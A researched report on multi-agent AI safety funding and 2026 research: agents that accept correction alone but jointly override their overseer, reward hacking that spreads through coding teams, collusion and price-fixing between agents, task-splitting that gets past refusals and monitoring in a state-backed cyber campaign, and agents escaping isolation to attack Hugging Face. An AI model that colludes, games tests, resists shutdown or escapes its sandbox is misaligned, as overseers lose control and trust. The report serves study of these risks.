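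The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* page cites a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll that guarantees a principal a minimum expected payoff even when it doesn't know all of an agent's options. Suppose the principal pays the agent half of whatever it produces, and knows that the agent could produce 100 at a cost to itself of 20, leaving the agent with 30. The agent will choose an option unknown to the principal only if it expects to earn at least 30 from it. Since the principal gets an equal half, it can also expect at least 30. The guarantee holds as long as the worst outcome is producing nothing, but fails if the agent can also cause enormous damage without paying its share of the loss. The institute asks researchers to find the best contract when such sabotage is possible.

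The collusion part of the agenda is more directly about groups of AI systems. Developers may want one model to monitor another, or two models to argue opposite sides before a judge. Such plans often assume the models are independent, and the institute asks for a precise definition of independence under which these plans would work.

"Independent" can mean several things. Two copies of a model that cannot exchange messages are independent in that neither can influence the other. But they will tend to make the same mistakes, and each can guess what the other will do, so they might both keep quiet about misconduct without arranging it. Models from two rival companies may make different mistakes, but if both score better when nobody raises an alarm, they share an interest in silence. Models rewarded for exposing each other's errors would have opposed interests, but they could still miss the same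 attack if they learned from the same data.

Different safety methods require different relationships between models. Debate requires models that gain from exposing flaws in each other's arguments. A quarantine against infectious jailbreaks requires models that cannot pass messages to each other. Multiplying the miss rates of several monitors is valid only if their misses are statistically independent. If a safety case merely calls a monitor "independent", an evaluator cannot tell which of these claims to check.

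At least one Alignment Project grant is clearly about groups of agents. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four Canadian projects that each receive $165,000 for a year, with a possible extension. In one, Zhijing Jin proposes to use game theory to give provable guarantees against misaligned behaviour when several agents work together. Jin also co-authored the paper by Duclaux and colleagues on open-source game theory, but this overlap is not enough to count the paper as an output of the grant.

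The paper does address another of the institute's questions, which is how much agents should be able to observe about each other. Duclaux and colleagues treat this as something a designer can set. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be running. The belief assigns 100% to the correct program under full transparency and is the same for every opponent when there is no transparency. With partial transparency, an agent might learn only that its opponent runs on the same family of models.

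Greater transparency made more collusion possible in equilibrium. It also led to more collusion under replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. The second finding matters because players may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists. The experiments used small programs, so they suggest a direction for designing a monitoring system but don't show how often language models would collude in one.

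Two other Alignment Project grants could help indirectly. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives around deployed AI systems, including "memory design", the deliberate choice of what a system remembers. The UK AI Security Institute describes this work mainly in terms of AI systems and their users, but it might also apply to collusion, since an agent that forgets past dealings cannot reward a partner for earlier silence. Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is working on statistics for failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. If 3,000 independent tests produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand at 95% confidence. A safety case for a group of agents needs some way to show that failures are rarer than this without running many more tests, because tests of whole groups are slow and expensive.

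### Scaling Trust

Scaling Trust has more money than any other programme described here. It is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes it as a programme backed by nearly £50 million to enable AI agents to coordinate securely on people's behalf, online and in the physical world. Nearly all of the programme concerns interactions between agents, but ARIA approaches them through cryptography and engineering and says little about whether the agents themselves are cooperative.

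According to Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the programme's thesis is that agents need infrastructure for making "contracts" securely, automatically and in large numbers, without an intermediary. Such infrastructure could allow new kinds of coordination and preserve pluralism, presumably because deals would not all have to go through a few large platforms. CoopEval gives some support to the claim about coordination, since the models it tested did best with enforced contracts. Scaling Trust is trying to build the means of enforcement that companies lack when their agents meet on the open internet.

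Three of the projects show how different the approaches are:

- Amanda Prorok at the University of Cambridge leads work on watermarks in the movements of robots. The goal is to certify the policy, or decision rule, that controls a robot when it works among others.
- Dovetail automates the design of the protocols through which agents interact. It belongs to the Institute for Decentralized AI, which also received one of the AI Safety Fund's two multi-agent grants.
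- A theory team is developing "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof along with each answer.

Arithmetic gives a simple example of the last idea. Suppose an agent reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. The recipient can confirm that 18 divides both numbers, but a larger number might divide them too. So the agent adds that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side of this equation, so it must divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18. The recipient then knows that the answer is right without knowing anything about the agent, its training or its motives.

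A guarantee like this suits dealings between companies better than most evidence about behaviour. In the earlier example, the retailer could rely on a proof from the supplier's agent even if the supplier replaced its model overnight. But only some claims can be proved this way. An agent can prove that it added up an invoice correctly, but not that it will deliver good products next month or that it has no secret arrangement with a competitor.

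Secure contracts also create a risk, because a system that enforces every agreement will enforce price-fixing agreements too. Safety therefore depends on which contracts the system accepts as well as how securely it enforces them.

ARIA calls its current teams a starting cohort and awards new grants every quarter. It plans to test the tools in a competition called the Arena, with open-ended tasks and hostile participants. The Arena could produce evidence for a safety case, such as a record of how many attacks a protocol survived and what the attackers tried. So far, the projects ARIA lists are still in progress.

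### The joint call of June 2026

On 11 June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, CAIF and ARIA announced a joint call for research on multi-agent safety, with support from Google's charity, Google.org. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds science and technology, manages the call. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation and that nobody has the tools to predict or measure how large groups of them behave collectively.

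The maximum of $10 million is more than two and a half times the total value of the CAIF grants listed up to July 2025. Applicants could request up to $300,000 for a pilot study or focused investigation, or $300,000 to $1 million for a more ambitious project. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000 each. Projects last one or two years. Companies may take part but not lead, and according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers also consider whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem anyway.

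Three papers inspired the call: CAIF's own catalogue of multi-agent risks, the Scaling Trust thesis, and Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety". The last paper starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will first appear in a network of specialised systems. None of these systems would be an AGI by itself, and they would differ in their tools, data, memory and resources.

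This possibility is a problem for safety cases based on an AI system's inability to cause harm. Suppose one agent can write code that breaks into computers but has no internet access, a second has access but cannot write the code, and a third can pay for servers. Tests would correctly show that none of them can carry out a large cyberattack alone, but the three together might manage it. If they belong to different companies, no developer would have tested the combination.

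The research agenda has four clusters:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds.** The funders want realistic environments in which agents built on frontier models interact for long periods, with tools, memory, budgets and ways to communicate.
- **The science of agent networks.** Researchers should work out how the properties of individual agents affect the group, how failures and attacks spread, and whether a group's abilities can jump suddenly as it grows. The agenda also asks for usable definitions of a "collective agent", since some existing ones require far too many observations to apply.
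- **Agent infrastructure.** This covers identity, reputation, commitment and similar features of the systems through which agents deal with each other. The funders prefer to test and strengthen existing protocols, because network effects make established ones hard to replace.
- **Oversight and control.** Projects might detect collusion from partial records, trace a failure to the agent that caused it, or limit how fast agents act so that a volatile network can settle.

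Familiar solutions, such as reputation, may not work for AI agents. A human trader who cheats has to live with a damaged reputation, but the owner of a cheating agent can delete it and start a new one under another name, or run a thousand copies that praise each other. The funders therefore reject proposals that simply apply human reputation systems to AI agents.

Schmidt Sciences was already supporting work on oversight. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing cooperative groups of agents for collusion, acknowledges support from the organisation's AI Safety Science programme and several US National Science Foundation grants.

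Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to notify applicants in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's website listed no winners in mid-November, and the funders do not appear to have announced any awards by early December. The call has therefore produced a research agenda but no results yet.

The funders describe the lack of good testbeds as the first major bottleneck, because without them it is hard to compare results in the other three areas. Yet they are funding all four areas at once, for two years at most, so a team working on oversight may finish before the testbed it needs exists. The funders try to reduce this risk by encouraging collaborations and by letting applicants in other areas request particular testbeds.

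### When to trust a simulation

The most important requirement for a safety case is in the first cluster, where Schmidt Sciences and its partners ask for testbeds that let researchers establish the deployment conditions under which conclusions from a simulation "should and should not be trusted". A developer needs to know these conditions to use a simulated result as a premise.

One way to meet the requirement would be to use a simulation to predict how a real system will behave, then check the prediction against that system. Suppose a simulated marketplace predicts that 3% of negotiations between purchasing and sales agents will break down even though a deal was possible. A company checks this against 10,000 real negotiations. The prediction holds for routine orders but not for large ones, where human managers step in. The company could then use the simulation as evidence about routine orders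 but would need other evidence for large ones.

This works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose the simulation predicts one serious failure in every 100,000 negotiations, and failures are independent. If the prediction is right, 10,000 real negotiations will contain no failures about 90% of the time. But if the true rate is ten times higher, they will still contain none about 37% of the time. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the simulation is right about the failures that matter most to a safety case. Researchers might do better to compare more common events that come before a failure, such as attempts to coordinate that a monitor catches. They would then need to argue that the rare failures develop from those events in the same way in the simulation and in real negotiations.

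Large simulations of frontier models are expensive, so the funders suggest using smaller models trained to imitate them. The smaller models may be accurate in ordinary negotiations and still differ in their ability to collude. In the hidden-message experiments that Hammond and colleagues cite, the weakest model never succeeded. A simulation could therefore show no collusion simply because the smaller models are incapable of it. Replacing some of them with the full model in a sample of runs would be a sensible check.

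The funders also welcome methods that use data from real deployments. When agents have different principals, each company holds only its own part of the record and may regard it as a trade secret. The call funds research, but applicants would still have to persuade companies to share their logs.

### What the exclusions say about earlier funding

The list of topics that the funders will not support is unusually specific. Much of the work that CAIF and others paid for earlier would have trouble qualifying:

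| Excluded from the joint call | Earlier funded work that comes close |
|---|---|
| Toy systems, such as repeated matrix games, without a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents | Program equilibrium at FOCAL; CoopEval |
| Work mainly meant to improve agents' abilities, including general cooperative ability | The Melting Pot and Concordia contests |
| Training agents to cooperate and testing them only alone or in pairs | Opponent shaping |
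| AI that helps people cooperate | Doshi-Velez's support for humanitarian negotiators; Foresight's tools for group decisions |
| Safety of individual agents | Apollo Research's AI Safety Fund project on monitors for scheming agents |

The funders exclude some topics on the list because other programmes pay for them, not because the work was poor. They say research on simple games and simulated societies has made important progress, and a project on simple games can still qualify if it has a convincing method for extending the results. The agenda also draws on older theory. In the section on commitment, the funders cite Tennenholtz's 2004 paper on program equilibrium and ask for agents that delegate to sub-agents whose code others can check.

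The funders, including CAIF, imply a criticism of toy systems by excluding them. After five years of grants, researchers knew a good deal about when agents cooperate in small games but very little about whether the same agents would cooperate at work. Another study limited to games would add to what is already better understood. Tilli had reached a similar conclusion about simulated dilemmas in the essay CAIF published in November 2025.

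The joint call's rule on cooperative ability is also stricter than CAIF's policy of differential progress, under which a project could qualify by advancing cooperative skills more than harmful ones. The call excludes any project whose main contribution is a system that performs better at a task, however the applicants describe it. CAIF's first grant, which helped set up FOCAL, supported game theory meant to make agents better at cooperating. An applicant with the same aim in 2026 would need to show a clear safety purpose and probably test the work on a realistic group of agents.

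This change disadvantages basic theory, which takes a long time to become useful. "Program Equilibrium", the first work on that concept, could not have described a credible route to language-model agents in 2004. If every funder adopted the same rule, nobody would pay for the next idea of that kind. For now, the Alignment Project fills part of the gap, since its agenda includes open problems in open-source game theory.

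The funders also exclude solutions that need one principal to control all the agents, on the grounds that these do not work when agents belong to different companies. But they acknowledge that most present deployments have a single principal. The macrosystem in Clymer and colleagues' framework also has one. For the framework's sixth step, which covers interactions between subsystems, the developer can use powers that no one has over a rival's agents, such as reading every message, changing what each agent knows and shutting them all down. The joint call excludes research that depends on those powers.

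Some of the funded work should still help with the sixth step. A method that detects collusion from partial records should work at least as well for a developer with complete records, and a realistic testbed could run one company's agents as easily as agents from several companies. Research on how best to use full control over a group of agents will need funding from elsewhere, such as the Alignment Project, which seeks work on how to prevent agents from colluding with the system that monitors them.

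## 2026: proofs and experiments on whether safe agents make safe groups

Two proofs from 2026 show that safety is not compositional in general, meaning that a group can be unsafe even when each of its members is safe. A developer therefore can't generally rely on testing agents one at a time, and the last step of Clymer and colleagues' framework, on interactions between subsystems, generally needs its own evidence. Experiments from the same year measure how much the behavior of groups differs from what their members do alone, and some of the results are reassuring.

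### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The usual model of this comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the model, an agent is considering an action but doesn't know whether its human overseer would benefit. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the overseer decide. Acting gives both of them a payoff *u*, which may be negative, and switching off gives 0. If the overseer always decides correctly, waiting gives *u* when *u* is positive and 0 otherwise, so waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off.

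Real overseers make mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, a paper at the AAMAS 2026 conference on autonomous agents, assume that the overseer approves the action with probability

e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1).

The overseer is nearly always right when β is small and decides almost at random when it is large. Suppose the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent is willing to wait exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is too confident to expect to benefit from a fallible person's opinion.

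The paper then adds a second agent. Each agent controls one action, both answer to the same person, and everyone receives the same payoff, though the agents may disagree about what that payoff will be. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is off. The group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, each agent likes waiting at least as much as acting or switching off.

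In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. An agent can launch its campaign, which overrides the manager's off switch, or scrap it, or wait. If both campaigns run, they split the budget and the payoff is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. The table gives the payoff each agent expects, with agent 1 first:

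| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

The group fails in four steps:

1. Each agent is corrigible alone. If the other campaign is off, waiting gives 0.49 and launching gives 0.48.
2. Suppose both wait. The manager might then mistakenly run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. By launching, agent 1 rules this out and raises its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41.
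3. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too.
4. Agent 1 now expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting, so it has no reason to go back. Both agents override the manager, and this is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises.

Safety returns if the payoffs simply add up to *u*₁ + *u*₂, because whatever agent 2 does then changes all of agent 1's options by the same amount, and agent 1 still prefers to wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that under this condition, a group of any size is corrigible exactly when each member is. The guarantee can fail with even a small interaction, such as two actions earning an extra 0.15 when both happen. An agent with a mean of 0.4 would wait if it were alone, but when the other agent acts, its own action is worth 0.55 on average and it stops waiting.

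Agrawal and colleagues also give a more general test of whether an agent will wait while another acts. A developer can apply the single-agent rule to the difference the agent's action makes in that situation. Launching campaign 1 alongside campaign 2 changes the payoff by 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂. Agent 1 expects this to be about 0.38, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting is 0.16. Agent 1 fails by a wide margin, although it narrowly passed the original test.

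The model also suggests two practical remedies. The first is an overseer who makes no mistakes, because waiting is then never worse than acting, whatever the other agent does. The second is to make launching impossible without approval, because the failure requires agents that can override the off switch.

The result covers only agents that choose once, at the same moment, without communicating, and with fixed beliefs. The example is close to the threshold, and agent 1 gains only 0.02 by abandoning the safe outcome. Agrawal and colleagues report that the same failure appears under many other ways of combining payoffs, and call it the norm. Still, nobody has shown that language-model agents weigh their options this way. Individual corrigibility is also hard to establish. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that an agent that knows things its overseer doesn't may avoid shutdown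 even if the overseer is perfectly rational.

The proofs cover a single principal. An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues informally illustrates the case of two principals with two countries whose cyber-defence systems detect the same threat. If both systems wait for their governments, each gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should therefore do what it expects the other to do. Neither country can ensure a safe outcome alone, because the outcome depends on both systems' expectations of each other.

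### Two harmless agents and a forbidden result

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) studies what agents can do rather than what they prefer. The model has a set of capabilities and a set of rules, each specifying that certain capabilities together produce another. An agent's "closure" is everything it can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. The agent is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

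The smallest example has one rule, under which two capabilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, together produce a third, *f*, which is forbidden. In a hospital, *u*₁ might be reading patient records, *u*₂ posting to a public website, and *f* publishing patient records.

- Agent A has only *u*₁. The rule also needs *u*₂, so nothing happens. A's closure is {*u*₁}, which is safe.
- Agent B has only *u*₂. Its closure is {*u*₂}, which is also safe.
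- Together they have {*u*₁, *u*₂}. The rule now applies, and the closure becomes {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

The failure depends on the rule requiring more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, anything the pair could reach would follow from a capability that one agent already had, and testing that agent would have found it.

Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new, and notes that security researchers have studied for decades how people combine permissions to gain forbidden access, but argues that developers of modular AI systems need to take such combinations into account. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks in which agents use several tools, and found "and"-type rules in 42.6% of them. Most such rules are harmless, such as one that requires both a price and a visa check to book a flight. The figure therefore shows that agents' tools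 often combine, but not how often the result is dangerous.

An existence proof like this means that a developer needs a further argument to conclude that a deployed group of agents is safe, even if each agent tested safe. The proof does not give the probability of harm. A hospital could run both agents for years without publishing a record, because the agents never exchange data or because B refuses to post it. The model does not account for this, since it treats every action an agent could take as one it has taken. A developer could list the dangerous combinations in advance and check each group against the list, as Spera proposes, but the check would miss any combination that nobody had thought of.

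Such a list can also go out of date. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a delivery system in which a supervisor closes a region by withholding new routes. The agents that check routes learn to keep old ones, and repair agents learn to restore broken connections, so vehicles keep entering the closed region even though each agent passes its own permission check. Han and Boyle would require a current authorisation when each vehicle is dispatched, which works wherever the route came from.

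Groups can also break a rule in simpler ways. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes customer-service agents that can each pay compensation up to a limit. If the limit is $50 per agent and the company allows $100 per customer, three agents that each pay the same customer $50 break the company's rule while keeping to their own. The customer's problem still gets solved, so a test of task success would miss the violation. Ma and colleagues built simulated company workflows to study such cases. They count a failure only if the log shows where the agents' work interacted and how this contributed to breaking a specific rule. In their experiments, locally reasonable actions repeatedly broke company-wide rules.

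### How cheating spreads through a team

The largest set of experiments concerns reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, so they could pass only by cheating. Vaid told them not to tamper with tests or write code that recognised a test's inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and about 80% of these ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

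In one of the cleanest comparisons, agents could open a record of their team-mates' work, and Vaid varied the number of cheats in it that carried the label "accepted". The table shows the share of agents that then cheated:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat was enough to make most agents cheat. The 44% in the first column is also high, since only 7% of Luna agents cheated when they worked alone in another experiment. Vaid traced this kind of difference to one sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty record and without the sentence. A developer's instructions can therefore encourage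 cheating before any agent has seen an example.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them afterwards still cheated. This is probably because rejection shows that the system doesn't tolerate the cheat but leaves a working method visible to other agents. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

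Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents never did. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated reached 30% within a few rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap may overstate the neighbours' influence, because a problem that is easy to cheat on would produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours. The experiments in which Vaid controlled the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

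Other results from the same study are encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In teams, however, cheating carried over within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The 70% rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes.

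Honest agents could also slow the spread of cheating by objecting. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did so after one warning in the team chat, and 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the cheating rates cannot be assumed to hold for other systems. But coding agents that share a repository are among the most common groups in use, and their developers can apply the study's method by showing each agent graded work from its team-mates before measuring how often it cheats.

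### Groups that divide the work

Dividing a task among agents can change behaviour even when no agent sets a bad example. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with groups on consultancy and software tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. On average, the groups did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the work they did produce was also less harmful. In a task about detecting sepsis in intensive care, for example, single agents tended to put more weight on avoiding missed cases. Human raters also judged the groups' proposals less ethical.

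One possible reason is that a specialist sees too little of the task to refuse it. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful requests to a single GPT-4o agent and to several kinds of group built on the same model. Of 100 browser tasks, the single agent completed 10, while a coordinator with two specialists, each controlling different browser functions, completed 38. The single agent read the whole request and usually refused it, but each specialist received only a small step, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.

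Some groups were safer than the single agent. A coordinator that directed one executor a step at a time completed only 3 of the 100 harmful tasks, compared with 10 for the single agent, although the difference could partly be chance. Both completed 93% of the harmless tasks, and the group with two specialists completed 95%, so the differences in safety do not simply reflect how well the groups worked. Across three environments, Hagag and colleagues found that most group designs were more vulnerable than a single agent, but no design was always safest. A test result for one arrangement of agents is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both use the same model.

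### Collusion, conflict and identical mistakes

The studies so far concern groups that fail unintentionally, while *Colosseum* tests whether agents deliberately work together against the group's purpose. Agents share a scored task, such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and the researchers give two of them a private channel. The researchers measure collusion by how far the group's score falls below its normal level. A separate language model also reads the conversations and judges whether the agents sound as if they are colluding.

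The researchers tested 19 models, and most showed some tendency to collude once they had a private channel, although nobody had told them to. The term covers mild behaviour, however. One of the paper's examples of unprompted collusion is a message that only divides up jobs to avoid duplication. The study also found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often chose harmless actions. Monitoring only messages could therefore raise false alarms, while monitoring only actions could miss a plan that has not yet succeeded.

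Agents can collude without a private channel. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had three to eight agents act as competing sellers with identical costs and told them to maximise their own profits. With a private channel, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Restricting communication, which Drexler had proposed as a fairly easy defence against collusion, did not work here because a market needs public prices.

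In a study of conflict, Anthropic's researchers also told three copies of a model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language, without telling any copy about the other two. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Each task would have been harmless for an agent working alone.

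How the conflicts ended depended on the model. In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The truces often included an apology and a request for a human to decide. But some came only after one agent had locked the others out, so agents with a high truce rate may still do damage before they settle.

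Other Anthropic tests bear on correlated failure, which Hammond and colleagues had warned about but not measured. When 30 agents on the same model began building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In a test with a shared job queue, agents sent 2.4 million requests and got only 117 jobs accepted. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models.

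A group can also ignore a member that has the right answer. Anthropic's researchers divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents, so that the shared facts favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running on other models in 17% to 36%. When several agents review something together, the one that notices a danger may therefore not persuade the others.

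### Reassuring results on spread and ability

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a kind of spread between agents that developers can largely prevent. A "mind virus" is an idea or goal that makes an agent pass it on to others. In the main experiment, six agents worked on a coding project, and one of them carried a prompt designed to spread a belief. Another model had improved such prompts over many generations by keeping the versions that spread best. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

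Harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate people took hold in groups running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Even agents that adopted the belief rarely took serious actions. In the Gemini runs, agents often wrote files to preserve the belief, but they sent commands to probe the surrounding network in only 1 of 20 runs. The belief also spread much less when it had to pass through one agent to reach the rest.

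To study larger networks, Papadopoulos and colleagues passed beliefs along chains of up to ten agents whose conversation history was wiped after each meeting. The content often changed on the way, as when a message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of Linux computers. If an infected agent converts a share *p* of those it meets, a belief keeps spreading only when each infected agent meets more than about 1/*p* others, which is more than six if *p* is 16%. Lowering either the share converted or the number of meetings can stop an outbreak, so a developer doesn't have to make every agent immune.

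The simplest defence, a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions, worked best and made the agent almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk, and caution that larger and more capable groups may be harder to protect with such defences.

This seems to conflict with Vaid's experiments, where agents cheated even though their instructions forbade it. A likely explanation is that following a mind virus means abandoning the task, while copying a cheat helps an agent appear to finish it. If so, developers cannot assume that a warning that stops one kind of spread will stop another.

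Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 open-source projects for software flaws, and compared them with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found about 10 flaws per million tokens, compared with about 3 for the independent agents, which looks like a large advantage.

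However, the independent agents were confined to the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. If this held generally, a developer could estimate what a group can do from one agent's ability and the amount of computing available. That would make the sixth step of Clymer and colleagues' framework much easier for this kind of ability.

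There are reasons for caution. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both reveals more than either alone. The narrower comparison also removes one of the group's advantages, its freedom to choose where to search. The group's agents built tools and began to specialise, and Anthropic predicts that coordinated groups will eventually do better than independent agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real incident in which agents became more capable by using exploits that others had shared on a message board.

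### Who paid for the results

Only two of these works have a known link to outside research funding:

| Work | Source of support | Funded output? |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | MATS and the Pivotal Research Fellowship | Yes |
| *Colosseum* | Schmidt Sciences and the US National Science Foundation | Yes |
| Vaid | Harvard Business School, Vaid's employer | No |
| Anthropic | In-house research | No |
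| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Swiss university EPFL | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Microsoft and two universities; no known grant | No |
| Spera | The company Minerva CQ; no known grant | No |
| Hagag and colleagues | No known grant | No |
| *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* | No known grant | No |

Hammond works at the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), but the off-switch paper acknowledges no CAIF grant, so the proof does not count as CAIF's output. Spera and Vaid also have interests to declare. A provisional patent covers Spera's methods, and Vaid owns part of a start-up that simulates groups of agents for companies.

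## 2025 and 2026: incidents with groups of agents, and how developers' safety arguments treat them

The proofs and experiments of 2026 dealt with mathematical models and test environments, but groups of agents have also acted against real organisations. Two developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed three such incidents between November 2025 and August 2026. Hackers organised the agents in one incident, while in the other two, agents that should have worked separately found ways to cooperate.

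### A spying campaign in harmless-looking steps

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that hackers ran with the company's model, Claude. The Chinese state backed the group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The hackers tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work independently, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that they breached a small number of their targets.

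The hackers told Claude it was working for a cybersecurity firm testing defences. They also had Claude break the campaign into tasks that looked innocent and hand these to other Claude agents. A request to list the computers on a network, for instance, could easily come from the network's owner. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the purpose connecting the tasks. Hagag and colleagues later measured the same weakness in groups of browser agents.

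All the agents here had the same principal and did what it asked. The controls failed because they checked each piece of work separately.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The second incident was unplanned and much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a specified flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve secret text, called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had intended the agents to work in isolation and without internet access. The agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software, and they reached the internet through the same service.

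OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs five days of activity from about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the participants were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

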